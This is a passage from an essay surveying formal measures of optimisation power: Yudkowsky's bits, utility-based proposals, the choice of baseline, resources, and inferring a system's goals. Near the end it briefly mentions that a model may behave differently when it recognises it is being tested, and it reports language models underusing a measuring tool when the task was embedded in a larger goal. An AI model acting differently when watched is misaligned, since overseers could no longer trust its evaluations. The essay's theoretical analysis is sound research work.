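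A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* describes two tasks that can have exactly the same score. The first is to find the number that, added to a given number, produces a given total, which takes a single subtraction. The second is Boolean satisfiability, which means setting each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. No known method does this quickly for every formula. Suppose the missing number has 300 binary digits, and the formula has 300 variables and one solution. A random guess has a one-in-2^300 chance of success in each task, so solving either scores 300 bits. By this measure, a pocket calculator that does the subtraction is as powerful as a machine that could solve any satisfiability problem.

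The measure can also give a very capable system a low score. For example, an AI's only goal might be that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. The coin could land on its edge, so the chance of it not landing heads is already slightly above half, and the AI can score at most slightly less than 1 bit. It scores no more if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around a star, to power an endless check that the coin is gone. The highest possible score depends only on the baseline probability of the best outcome, so it is low whenever that outcome was already likely.

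### Results, effort and impressiveness

Yudkowsky replied that Ord's string looks easy only to someone who can see the pattern. (He called it the alternating-bits problem, which also has just two solutions and so gets the same score.) Someone who didn't know the rule and could only submit random strings to a checker would find Ord's string harder than the song. People think of the short program so quickly that they don't notice the work.

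He therefore distinguishes optimisation power from what he calls impressiveness, which depends on how humans search. People start from a base level of intelligence, so they give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would never find them. They also give credit for a method only once. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the program once, and they would not find a thousand wins a thousand times as impressive as the program. But Deep Blue had to find its moves in every game, so each win added bits to its optimisation power. On this view impressiveness is more complicated than optimisation power, and an account of it would have to include facts about human minds.

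A similar argument was that the measure ignores the shape of the landscape being searched. Suppose two landscapes have equal area and a single highest point, which is the target, but one is a smooth hill and the other a mountain range. Reaching the target scores the same number of bits in both. A method that always steps uphill will reach the top of the hill, but in the mountains it will probably get stuck on a lower peak. Yudkowsky classed this as a question about effort. Effort depends on who is searching, because a landscape that is rugged for one method may be smooth for another. For example, the options a human designer can easily reach differ from those a mutation in DNA can reach.

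Another commenter later distinguished power from effort. One observes power from outside, by looking only at a mind's effects and not at its method of search. Effort is closer to the amount of computation used, such as the number of rounds of search multiplied by the computation in each, and is undefined until one specifies the method. An exhaustive search that has time to finish therefore scores as many bits of power as an ingenious shortcut. Yudkowsky similarly counts a program that plays provably perfect draughts from the opening position as the most powerful possible optimiser for that task, though not the most efficient.

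This answers Ord's example if the score is meant to measure results, because a program that prints ten million zeros in a row does bring about an outcome that chance would almost never produce. The examples are still serious objections to treating the score as a measure of a system's general capacity. Bits measure how hard a task is for a random guesser, and the satisfiability example shows that two tasks can be equally hard for a guesser while one is much harder than the other for every known method.

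Averaging over many problems helps, as Yudkowsky suggested in his reply to Ord. Suppose a test has equal numbers of the 300-bit addition and satisfiability tasks, and any wrong answer scores zero. The calculator averages 150 bits, while a general satisfiability solver averages 300 because addition problems can also be written as logical formulas. But if 99% of the tasks were additions, the calculator would average 297, almost the same as the solver. The comparison therefore depends on how the tasks are weighted, and the bit counts don't determine the weights.

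Averaging is less helpful for the AI with the coin, because its score could rise above 1 bit only if someone gave it other goals. That is easy with a chess program that accepts new positions, but may be impossible with a system built around a single aim. The AI's low score is accurate, since the world is barely closer to its goal than chance would have left it, but it is a poor guide to what such a system can do or how much damage it might cause on the way.

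### The choice of baseline

For single outcomes on one task, with a fixed goal and baseline, the bits rank results exactly as the goal does, apart from ties between outcomes that would never occur by chance. The bits become useful when they are averaged or compared across tasks, and both uses depend heavily on the baseline.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one of its authors describes a robot that tidies a room. If the room had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, a tidy room scores 11 bits. If the chance was 1 in 20,000, it scores 14.3 bits, and few people could say which figure is right for their own room. If a cleaner already comes nine days out of ten, the score falls to 0.15 bits. By this measure, the same robot is either far more or far less powerful than a routing program that scores 3 bits for getting a parcel delivered on the best of eight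 days, depending on whether there is a cleaner.

Garrett Baker objected that, under this measure, knowing more about a system would make it less of an optimiser, since its success wouldn't surprise someone who wrote the algorithm and knows where it will end up. Altair replied that the measure is a direct application of Bayes' rule, so it is relative to a prior (a probability distribution chosen in advance) by design. It measures how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present, whatever one actually believes. The programmer can therefore be certain that the robot will tidy the room and still credit it with 11 bits.

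This defence meets Baker's objection but leaves the choice of prior open, as Altair accepts. His example is a rocket that carries samples home from another planet. One could treat every location between the planets as equally likely, or every outcome that releases the same energy from the fuel, or every orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site. The more one assumes about the rocket, the less surprising its arrival becomes, and Altair says the right prior is "relative to what you care about measuring against".

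A critic in the same discussion as Baker considers the default distribution "the entire problem". A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, so a sensible baseline must make getting one less likely in the desert. But anyone who can assign those probabilities already knows a good deal about which task is harder, and the measure was partly meant to establish that.

Treating every option as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the task is to find the shortest program that reproduces the human genome. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that the task is probably just as hard whether the search allows programs of up to one gigabyte or up to ten. But with a uniform baseline, the higher limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score for the same answer.

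Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, raises a deeper difficulty in a passage that a commenter quotes under *Optimisation measures*. It starts from Yudkowsky's example in which a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict any of the turns but can predict the arrival. To measure the friend's optimisation power, one would imagine a driver who turns at random at each junction. But Yudkowsky actually expects the friend to reach the airport on time whichever way the car turns, because the friend knows the way. To get the baseline, he must ignore the friend's skill but keep his other beliefs about the city, the car and the roads.

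Nobody has a general procedure for that kind of forgetting. Demski suspects that any such procedure would need a way to detect agents in order to identify what to remove. The measure could then be used to check a suspected agent after the fact, but not to find one. This matters a great deal for a company, an economy or natural selection, where removing the optimiser would remove much of the world it acts on, but less for a robot in a room, which has a clear boundary and an off switch.

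Even when a system has a clear boundary, imagining that it doesn't exist can give strange results. Filan, in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), notes that water stays in a bottle much more reliably with a cap than without one, though the cap is only a rigid object. Yudkowsky's account can exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "an optimiser that wants the water to stay in". The liver is harder to exclude because it is complicated. Without it a person would die and stop earning, yet it would be odd to say that the liver optimises its owner's bank balance. Filan concludes that a good definition should look at the algorithm inside a system as well as its effects. No such definition has won general acceptance, according to Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, which still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case.

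Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) replaces improbability with robustness, meaning a system's ability to reach its target despite disturbances. If someone knocks down a wall of a house under construction, the builders put it back up and still finish the house. A bottle cap lacks this robustness, because it doesn't screw itself back on after someone removes it. Robustness also comes in degrees. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from many starting points, but a barrier can stop it. A robot with the same goal could lift the ball over the barrier, so it is the stronger optimiser by this standard, even if the ball ends up in the same place. Averaging a system's bits of optimisation over many disturbances would give robust systems higher scores, but it would still require a baseline for each disturbance.

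If a system can be switched off, one can estimate the baseline by experiment. One proposal for the robot example is to set up the same messy room twice and record what happens with and without the robot. This works well for low scores, but high scores require baseline probabilities too small for most experiments to estimate. To be 95% confident that a result has less than a one-in-a-million chance without the system, and so scores at least about 20 bits, one would need roughly three million runs with the system off and no successes.

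The experimenter also has to choose what to compare the system with. If a coding model is compared with random typing, almost any working program scores thousands of bits, mostly for being valid code, and the difference between a good model and a mediocre one is tiny by comparison. If the model is compared with last year's model, which would do as well one time in four, it scores 2 bits. That figure is much easier to estimate and more useful to a buyer, but it measures improvement over one particular model and would fall if the experimenter chose a stronger one.

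## Can the measure count how much better the outcome is?

Even with an agreed baseline, bits measure only how rare a result is, not how good it is. Armstrong complained about this in *How to measure optimisation power*. An AI's solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and Armstrong thought such an AI was nothing to fear.

Some commenters replied that this is a strength of the measure. They argued that if a far rarer solution is barely better, there is little room for improvement. One of them imagined a problem whose solutions are worth between 0 and 1, with half of them worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimisation is enough to reach that half, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. This is a fair defence of bits as a measure of difficulty, but judging how much a system's success matters also requires knowing the solutions' values.

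### When bits reward the worse gamble

The problem is more serious when results are uncertain. *Optimisation measures* gives an example with three outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4, each with a baseline chance of one in three. Suppose one system always gets the middle outcome, while another has an equal chance of getting the worst or the best.

The baseline chance of doing at least as well as the middle outcome is two in three, so the steady system scores 0.58 bits. The gambling system scores 0 bits for the worst outcome and log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for the best, an average of 0.79. The gambling system therefore scores higher in bits, but its expected utility (the average utility, weighted by probability) is only 2, while the steady system's is 3. The baseline's expected utility is 2.33, so the gambling system does worse by its own goal than if it had done nothing.

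Such cases arise for any measure that uses only the ranking of outcomes, because goals with the same ranking can favour different gambles, as the two parcel senders' goals did.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky suggests that, given a utility function, one could instead score a plan by how unlikely a randomly chosen plan is to have expected utility at least as high. This ranks the steady system above the gambling one. However, it still counts how many plans are at least as good, not how much better one plan is than another, so Armstrong's complaint applies to it too. It also requires a baseline distribution over plans.

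### The arbitrary zero and unit

One fix is to score each system by its gain in expected utility over the baseline. The steady system gains 0.67 and the gambling system loses 0.33. But the unit of utility is arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by ten would raise the steady system's gain to 6.7.

Dividing the improvement by the baseline's expected utility cancels the unit. The steady system's expected utility of 3 is 29% higher than the baseline's 2.33. But the zero point of the utility scale is also arbitrary, and adding 10 to every utility reduces the same improvement to 5%.

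Altair met this problem in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), where he tried to define power by how fast expected utility changes. He wanted power to be positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant power to produce exponential growth, because optimisers can use what they gain to gain more. The plain rate of change meets only the first condition, since a constant rate gives growth in a straight line. Dividing the rate by expected utility gives exponential growth, but the sign is wrong when expected utility is negative. A fall of 1 per hour from −10 would count as positive power. Altair therefore tentatively divided by the absolute value:

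$$\text{OP} = \frac{\frac{d}{dt}E[u]}{\left|E[u]\right|}$$

If expected utility is 100 and rising by 10 per hour, the power is 10% per hour. Adding 900 to every utility reduces it to 1% per hour. Altair accepted that the formula needs a true zero and suggested that having no resources at all might provide one, since a system with no resources cannot act. But having no resources describes the system's means, and nothing in its preferences between gambles requires utility to be zero at that point. A commenter also rejected the requirement that utility grow exponentially, arguing that it should do so only if power itself is growing. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) called Altair's attempt promising but inconclusive.

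MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried fixing the zero at the worst outcome. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, they ask what share of the baseline's expected utility, counted from the worst outcome up, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved:

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\sum_{y \succeq x} p(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,(u(y)-u_{\min})}$$

The unit cancels because this is a ratio. In the three-outcome case, the best outcome supplies four sevenths of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The middle and best outcomes together supply the whole total, so the middle outcome scores zero, the same as the worst. The steady system therefore gets 0 and the gambling system 0.40, which is still the wrong order.

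The formula is also sensitive to outcomes that cannot happen, which shouldn't affect the score at all. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 to the list raises the best outcome's score from 0.81 to 1.58 and the middle outcome's from 0 to 0.58, the same as their original scores in bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score as low as one likes, but their formula does not have this effect.

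### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility to bits by a different route. An efficient code gives likely outcomes short descriptions, so that an outcome with probability *m* takes −log₂ *m* bits. Wentworth turns a utility function into a probability model in which better outcomes are more likely. In base two, the model is

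$$m(x) = \frac{2^{u(x)}}{\sum_y 2^{u(y)}}$$

Each extra unit of utility makes an outcome's description one bit shorter, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length. The outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits to describe. The steady system averages 1.64 bits and the gambling system 2.64, so the measure correctly ranks the steady system higher.

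The size of the gap depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling the utilities to 0, 6 and 8 leaves the goal unchanged but widens the gap from one bit to two. Wentworth notes that every utility function has a family of such models, one for each positive scale factor. The bits are therefore units of utility, and are no more a measure of power than the utilities were.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested that real systems might supply the missing scale. A real system probably chooses better options more often rather than always choosing the best one, and the utility difference at which it starts to choose reliably could serve as a unit. Someone replied by asking how anyone would find that scale.

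Armstrong's dispute came up again in the comments on Wentworth's post. A critic imagined someone who likes three quarters of all possible states of the world. Reaching one of those states takes only 0.42 bits of optimisation, however terrible the other quarter is. Wentworth thought this was right because the target is large and easy to hit.

### Six requirements

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then state formal requirements for a measure based on utilities. The measure takes the baseline distribution *p*, the distribution *q* of outcomes when the system acts, and the utility function *u*. In the table, *r* is the distribution that some other system would produce, and *E* with a subscript is the expected utility under the distribution in the subscript.

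| Requirement | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | OP is continuous in *p*, *q* and *u* | Tiny changes in the probabilities or utilities don't make the score jump |
| Invariance under scaling | $\text{OP}(p,q,\alpha u)=\text{OP}(p,q,u)$ for $\alpha>0$ | The unit of utility doesn't matter |
| Invariance under translation | $\text{OP}(p,q,u+\beta)=\text{OP}(p,q,u)$ | The zero of utility doesn't matter |
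| Zero for unchanged expected utility | $\text{OP}(p,q,u)=0$ if $E_q[u]=E_p[u]$ | A system that does no better or worse than the baseline scores zero |
| Strict monotonicity | $\text{OP}(p,q,u)>\text{OP}(p,r,u)$ if $E_q[u]>E_r[u]$ | Higher expected utility means a higher score |
| Convex-linearity | $\text{OP}(p,\lambda q+(1-\lambda)r,u)=\lambda\,\text{OP}(p,q,u)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{OP}(p,r,u)$ for $0\le\lambda\le1$ | A random mixture of two results scores the weighted average of their scores |

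Convex-linearity makes it possible to score each outcome separately and then average the scores. This follows information theory, where the entropy of a source is the average information in its messages. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". A measure that changes when someone adds an impossible outcome to the list is weird, and one that only repeats expected utility is not interesting.

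Yudkowsky's bits meet the two invariance requirements and convex-linearity but fail the other three. They fail continuity because, if the value of the middle outcome rises gradually from 3 to 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits until the two tie, then drops to 0.58. Altair's formula, adapted to compare *q* with *p*, fails only invariance under translation, apart from a break where the baseline's expected utility is zero.

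### What the six requirements leave

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that any measure meeting all six requirements is expected utility with some choice of zero and unit. (One has to exclude goals that are indifferent between all outcomes. Shrinking any utility function towards indifference must leave the score unchanged, by the scaling requirement, but continuity would then force the score to be zero.)

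The proof begins with convex-linearity. Any distribution over outcomes is a mixture of certainties, just as the gambling system's is half a certain worst outcome and half a certain best one. The score must therefore be an average,

$$\text{OP}(p,q,u)=\sum_x q(x)\,v(x)$$

where *v*(*x*) is the score for bringing about outcome *x* with certainty. This makes *v* a utility function too. Strict monotonicity, with help from continuity when there are ties, ensures that *v* ranks all gambles exactly as *u* does. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of modern utility theory, two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and unit. And since the baseline itself must score zero, the zero has to be at the baseline's expected utility. That leaves

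$$\text{OP}(p,q,u)=\frac{E_q[u]-E_p[u]}{s(p,u)}$$

where *s* is a positive unit. To satisfy the invariance requirements, *s* must double when the utilities double and stay the same when someone adds a constant to all of them. Any continuous *s* that behaves this way gives a measure that meets all six.

The result doesn't prove that no useful measure exists, because "interesting" has no formal definition and the unit can depend on both the goal and the baseline. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call it only moderately strong evidence that a measure meeting the other six will fail the seventh. The choice of unit doesn't affect how systems rank within one task, but it matters a great deal for a general measure, which has to compare results across tasks.

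One possible unit is the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes. The steady system then scores 0.17 and the gambling system −0.08. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposed another unit, the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, which gives scores of 0.39 and −0.20.

The two units differ far more on the room-tidying robot. Suppose a tidy room is worth 1 and an untidy one 0, and the robot always succeeds. If the unit is the gap between the best and worst outcomes, the robot scores almost exactly 1, whether the room had a 1 in 2,048 or a 1 in 20,000 chance of being tidy without it. If the unit is the standard deviation, it scores 45 in the first case and 141 in the second. So with the standard deviation, less probable results score higher, and impossible outcomes don't affect the score. This unit also meets all six requirements wherever the baseline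 leaves some uncertainty about utility. It seems to give a more interesting measure than a bare restatement of expected utility, but the requirements don't favour it over the other unit.

Cancelling the zero and unit also does not make different goals comparable. Another commenter on the same post imagines two systems that are identical except that one has an easy goal and the other a nearly impossible one. The first will score higher on any measure based on success. The commenter would therefore compare scores only between systems that share a utility function, which is safe but prevents comparisons of power across tasks.

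### The least change that does as well

*Optimisation measures* develops a proposal by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant that gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five requirements. It starts from a measure of disturbance, which is how far an action shifts the probabilities of outcomes, for better or worse. The optimisation in a result is then the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would achieve at least the same expected utility.

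For the disturbance, the proposal uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D(p\,\|\,r)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same, and it grows as *r* gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under *p*. The score for an improvement is

$$\text{OP}(p,q,u)=\min_{r:\,E_r[u]\ge E_q[u]} D(p\,\|\,r)$$

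Take two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad, and a system that gets the good one 90% of the time. The smallest change that does as well is to raise the chance of the good outcome to exactly 90%, so the score is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.9}+\tfrac12\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.74 \text{ bits}$$

A system that gets the good outcome 99% of the time scores 2.33 bits, and one that always gets it scores infinity. Yudkowsky's averages for the same three systems are 0.9, 0.99 and 1 bit.

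Taking the minimum prevents a system from getting credit for changes that don't help. The steady system drastically changes the baseline by ruling out two of the three outcomes. But moving one sixth of the probability from the worst outcome to the best would give the same expected utility of 3, so the steady system scores only the 0.14 bits that this smaller change requires. If a system makes things worse, its score is the negative of the smallest change needed to get back to the baseline's expected utility. The gambling system scores −0.02, so the measure now ranks the two systems correctly.

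Without convex-linearity, however, the total score is no longer an average of scores for single outcomes. An evaluator could not score one on-time parcel on its own, and would first have to estimate the probabilities of all the outcomes.

The infinite score is a bigger problem. Any system that is certain to get the best outcome scores infinity if the baseline allowed anything worse. A machine that always turns a coin to heads gets the same score as a machine that always solves a hard mathematical problem, so the measure again fails to separate a system's strength from the ease of its task. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that other measures of disturbance are possible. Swapping *p* and *r* in the divergence would give the three systems in the two-outcome case finite scores of 0.53, 0.92 and 1 bit.

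Garrabrant's measure doesn't fully answer Armstrong either. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, going from a 50% to a 90% chance of success adds 0.4 to expected utility and 0.74 bits to the score. Going from 90% to 99% adds only 0.09 to expected utility but 1.59 bits to the score. The measure ranks results by value, but the differences between scores still reflect how hard the changes are.

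### Is a ranking enough after all?

Perhaps the measure should not have included value. One reader objected to strict monotonicity, the requirement that higher expected utility must mean more optimisation. Robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it may bring in less money than a menial job, but it doesn't obviously take less optimisation power. Strict monotonicity is a mistake if power means the ability to bring about difficult outcomes, but right if it means the ability to bring about valuable ones, since the difficulty of the robbery is then irrelevant.

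Altair has since moved away from utilities. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he argues that optimisation only means moving up an ordering. Agents need utilities because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results, but natural selection involves no such choice, since mutations simply occur and some organisms die. One of the authors replied that utilities might still describe such processes. If a ball rolling downhill lands in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, one could weight the holes to match. But they admitted it would be somewhat circular to infer a goal from a system's usual behaviour and then measure the system's power by that goal.

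Dovetail, the group that Altair's approach has shaped, defends orderings in *Order-theoretic optimization* by arguing that a theorem that assumes only an ordering should apply to more real systems, because it assumes less about the world. But Dovetail accepts on the same page that an ordering usually can't show whether one system optimises more strongly than another, and that the comparison typically also needs a probability measure or a utility function. An ordering may still be enough to define optimisation.

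MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take the orderings view seriously, but they also consider the opposite possibility, that a utility function already measures what they were looking for. They suspect that by following the analogy with information theory they may have put form ahead of substance, and that it might work better to look for a measure with a clear practical use in mind.

### Adding up a sequence of actions

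Most real systems act many times, and none of these proposals gives a settled way to combine the results. This is a particular problem for orderings. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* considers requiring that each state be no worse than the last, but this would exclude a system that accepts a small loss now for a larger gain later. One could instead convert each state into bits using a baseline and add them up, perhaps giving less weight to later ones. That turns the ordering into a set of numerical rewards, which the ordering was meant to avoid. Altair replies in a note to the post that one should never add up the states along the way, because only how good the later state is matters, but this still requires someone to choose when to measure that state.

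Utilities have a theory for sequences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach to repeated decisions. However, that is a theory of preferences, and it leaves open how much optimisation each step contains. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider this the most interesting direction for further work. They suggest requiring that the scores for two successive changes add up to the score for the whole change:

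$$\text{OP}(p_1,p_3,u)=\text{OP}(p_1,p_2,u)+\text{OP}(p_2,p_3,u)$$

Garrabrant's measure fails this test. Raising the chance of the good outcome from 50% to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and then raising it from 90% to 99%, with 90% as the new baseline, scores 0.21 bits. The two steps total 0.95 bits, but going directly from 50% to 99% scores 2.33 bits.

Adding this rule to the original six requirements would also narrow the choice of unit. The first step uses the unit for baseline *p*₁ and the second uses the unit for *p*₂, while the direct route uses only the unit for *p*₁. The totals can match for every sequence only if the two units are equal, so the unit cannot depend on the baseline. That rules out the standard deviation and leaves units set by the goal alone, such as the gap between the best and worst outcomes. With such a unit, a robot that always tidies the room gets nearly the same score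 whether the baseline chance of a tidy room was one in a thousand or one in a million.

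## How do resources and the system's own aims affect the measurement?

Two equally able systems can get different results on the same task because one has more resources or is pursuing a different goal from the one being scored. Both effects remain even when a measure corrects perfectly for the task's difficulty.

### Wealth, passwords and intelligence

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson said it wasn't yet clear what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power in the everyday sense, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. A billionaire can get a hospital built on an empty field by signing a cheque. If the chance of that happening without the billionaire was one in a million, the signature scores about 20 bits. Another reader called wealth a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is paying engineers to design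 it. The buyer's score then includes the engineers' optimisation.

Secret information can have the same effect as money. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* uses the term "keyholder" power for what people can do because they hold something specific, such as a random password or a bank login. It contrasts this with intelligence, described as the ability to gain access one wasn't given. Suppose a random 12-digit code opens a bank account. A single guess has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, so getting in scores 39.9 bits. A fool who has the code on a slip of paper scores the same as a burglar who finds a flaw in the bank's software. If the bank changes the code, the fool is locked out but the burglar may well get in again, so a series of tests with different codes would distinguish them.

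The effect of authority is harder to remove from a score than the effect of a password, because authority helps with almost every task. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power in the real world comes mostly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate. Its example is US President Donald Trump, whose power comes from leading a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, not from an exceptional brain. A president would therefore do well on a broad set of practical tasks, but the breadth of the tasks alone wouldn't show whose ability produced the results.

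Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing power from intelligence. In the discussion of *Optimization*, a reader objected that, on Yudkowsky's account, a man who loses his limbs immediately becomes less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the man becomes less powerful, but that his intelligence depends on how efficiently he uses the time, senses, muscles and computing capacity he has left. He added that if the man can still shape the world as he wants, he must be very intelligent.

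Measuring a system's optimisation power requires a boundary between the system and its resources. Another reader imagined two identical computers locked underground on the Moon, running the same software, where only one has enough energy to get itself out. That computer can affect the future far more. If the energy is part of the system, that computer is far more powerful, and if it isn't, the measure has to discount what the energy makes possible.

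In the comments on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, a reader proposed comparing what a system achieves with what it would achieve, on average, by sending random signals through its own outputs. A paralysed person can't raise an arm whatever signals the brain sends, so the missing option doesn't count against them. Similarly, being in a prison cell doesn't make a person less intelligent. Altair objected that a forest fire has no clear set of outputs, and that random signals can be a bad baseline for a powerful machine. For example, a car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car that does nothing stays still.

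The proposal also doesn't correct the high scores of people who succeed because they already have a code or money. Random keystrokes would almost never produce the fool's 12-digit code, and random hand movements would almost never sign the billionaire's cheque, so both still score highly.

### Dividing power by resources

Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher suggest measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory input. He thought these resources should count against the system, and proposed dividing its optimisation power by the resources it used. He therefore considers evolution stupid by human standards, even though it produced butterflies, which nobody can yet build. Evolution took 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, about 10^44 experiments, and human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would do far better.

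Without a correction for resources, a critic argued in the comments on *Optimization*, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility. Armstrong disputed this in the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*. He argued that if someone will destroy an AI in a year unless it produces something, the AI gets almost no credit for a search that would take centuries, so its score already reflects its limits. The critic answered that a ten-minute search and a ten-year search would then have different scores, so the measure wouldn't be well defined. Armstrong agreed that an algorithm has no score on its own, but thought that scoring a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, would solve the problem.

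The bank code illustrates both points. A program that tries a million codes per second needs up to 11.6 days to try them all. Its chance of success is 0.36% after an hour and 8.6% after a day, which gives average scores of 0.14 and 3.4 bits. After twelve days it scores the full 39.9 bits. Armstrong is right that each of these is a legitimate score for the program with a given deadline. But the program has no single score that holds for every deadline, and with no deadline it scores as high as the cleverest burglar.

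In this case division works fairly well, because the average score grows by about 0.14 bits per hour until the program has tried every code. But the rate depends on the machine. Richard Kennaway, commenting on *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (MinibearRex, 2012), suggested measuring bits per second but pointed out that the result is proportional to clock speed. A desk calculator sped up a billionfold would score a billion times higher without becoming intelligent.

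Counting operations instead of seconds removes the effect of clock speed, but dividing optimisation power by operations may still misjudge how well a mind is designed. Hanson told Yudkowsky that simply dividing by resources made little sense, and in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky conceded that the method was very naive. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he suspected that the 80-bit mind was much better designed.

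A comparison with random guessing supports him. The best of *n* random guesses is typically about a one-in-*n* result, so it scores roughly log₂ *n* bits. If each guess took one operation, a trillion operations would yield about 40 bits without any intelligence, and two trillion would yield only about 41, because doubling the number of guesses adds one bit. The first mind is therefore no better than this idealised guesser, while the second beats it by 39 bits, which means the guesser would need about 550 billion times as many guesses to match it. Because bits are logarithmic, they rarely grow in proportion to resources.

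Dividing by resources also requires adding different kinds of resources into a single total, and there is no agreed exchange rate between a second of time and a gigabyte of memory. Market prices supply one, but Yudkowsky points out that this leaves the valuation to hedge funds, and that prices can't be used to measure the intelligence of the economy that sets them. An observer can't infer the rate from the system's own choices either. If a system prefers extra memory to extra processing power, memory may be worth more for the task, or the system may be bad at using its processor.

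### A curve instead of a ratio

Hanson's alternative was a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. For an AI system, this means plotting its results at several budgets. Suppose system A solves 50% of a set of tasks when it has one hour for each and 55% when it has ten, while system B solves 30% and 80%. Dividing these scores by the hours allowed makes both systems look best at the smaller budget and hides B's overtaking of A. The curves show that A is the better choice for quick work and B for long work. A system whose curve is higher at every budget is the stronger one over that range. When the curves cross, neither system is stronger across the whole range, which leaves only the partial ordering that Yudkowsky expected he might have to accept.

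A curve can also show how well a system handles more resources than it usually has. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work better or be overwhelmed, and suggested treating this kind of scalability as one dimension of intelligence.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) let language models measure the height of toy blocks with a tool that made a random error each time, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error, but each further measurement helps less than the last. For an 8-centimetre block, the standard error is 0.8 cm after one measurement, 0.4 cm after four and 0.2 cm after sixteen.

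Most models estimated one block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task. When it was a step in building a tower, every model took significantly fewer measurements per block, and most models' estimates were much worse, even though they had the same tool and could have used it more. Someone who saw only the finished towers might conclude that the models were bad at measuring.

### When the system wants something else

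A low score shows weakness only if the system was trying to do what the score rewards. A parent who lets a child win at chess scores badly on winning, but the same moves may be very good ones if the goal is to keep the child interested in chess. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that someone is testing it.

If nobody knows the system's goal, an observer has to infer the goal and the power together. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer what the system prefers, using those preferences to infer how powerful it is, and then testing both conclusions by predicting what it does next. The inferred goal and power must together shorten the description of what happens, as his rule for positing a goal requires.

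Suppose a machine chooses one of eight doors in each round, and an apple is behind a randomly chosen door each time. Even someone who knows where each apple was needs 3 bits to record each choice, or 300 bits for a hundred rounds. A shorter message might state that the machine's goal is to get apples and that it finds them 90% of the time. If that statement takes 30 bits, the choices then take only about 75 more, for a total of 105. The message contains a goal (apples) and a level of power (90%), and it saves 195 bits. After only five rounds, recording the choices directly would take 15 bits, which is less than the statement alone. And if the apple's door was always the one with a light above it, the machine's goal might be the light, and the observer would have to put the apple and the light at different doors to find out.

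An observer can sometimes recognise skill without knowing the final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that work at high temperatures. The observer can tell that the cables carry electricity remarkably well without knowing what the aliens use it for. But an observer can also underestimate a system that understands the world better than they do, because its best plans will look like mistakes. Yudkowsky treats it as a warning sign when a system's plans keep turning out better than the observer expected.

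As with the thirty coin flips, the measure becomes trivial if the goal can be whatever the system did, since even a falling stone would then count as a perfect optimiser. One commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and taking the best result, then saw that everyone's goal would turn out to be obeying the laws of physics. Hanson raised the same problem under *Optimization*, but added that it didn't seem to cause much trouble in practice. Yudkowsky's explanation was that most things people call optimisers have preferences that stay the same for much longer than it takes to observe them, and that similar things, such as humans, tend to want similar things. A formal measure has to include some restriction of this kind on which goals it considers.

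### Charging for complicated goals

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, does this by subtracting the complexity of the goal. Her measure applies to a policy, meaning a rule that determines what a system does in every situation. It can be written as

$$g(\pi)=\max_{U,\,\zeta}\Big[\min_{\pi'} C(\pi')-C(U)-D(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)\Big]$$

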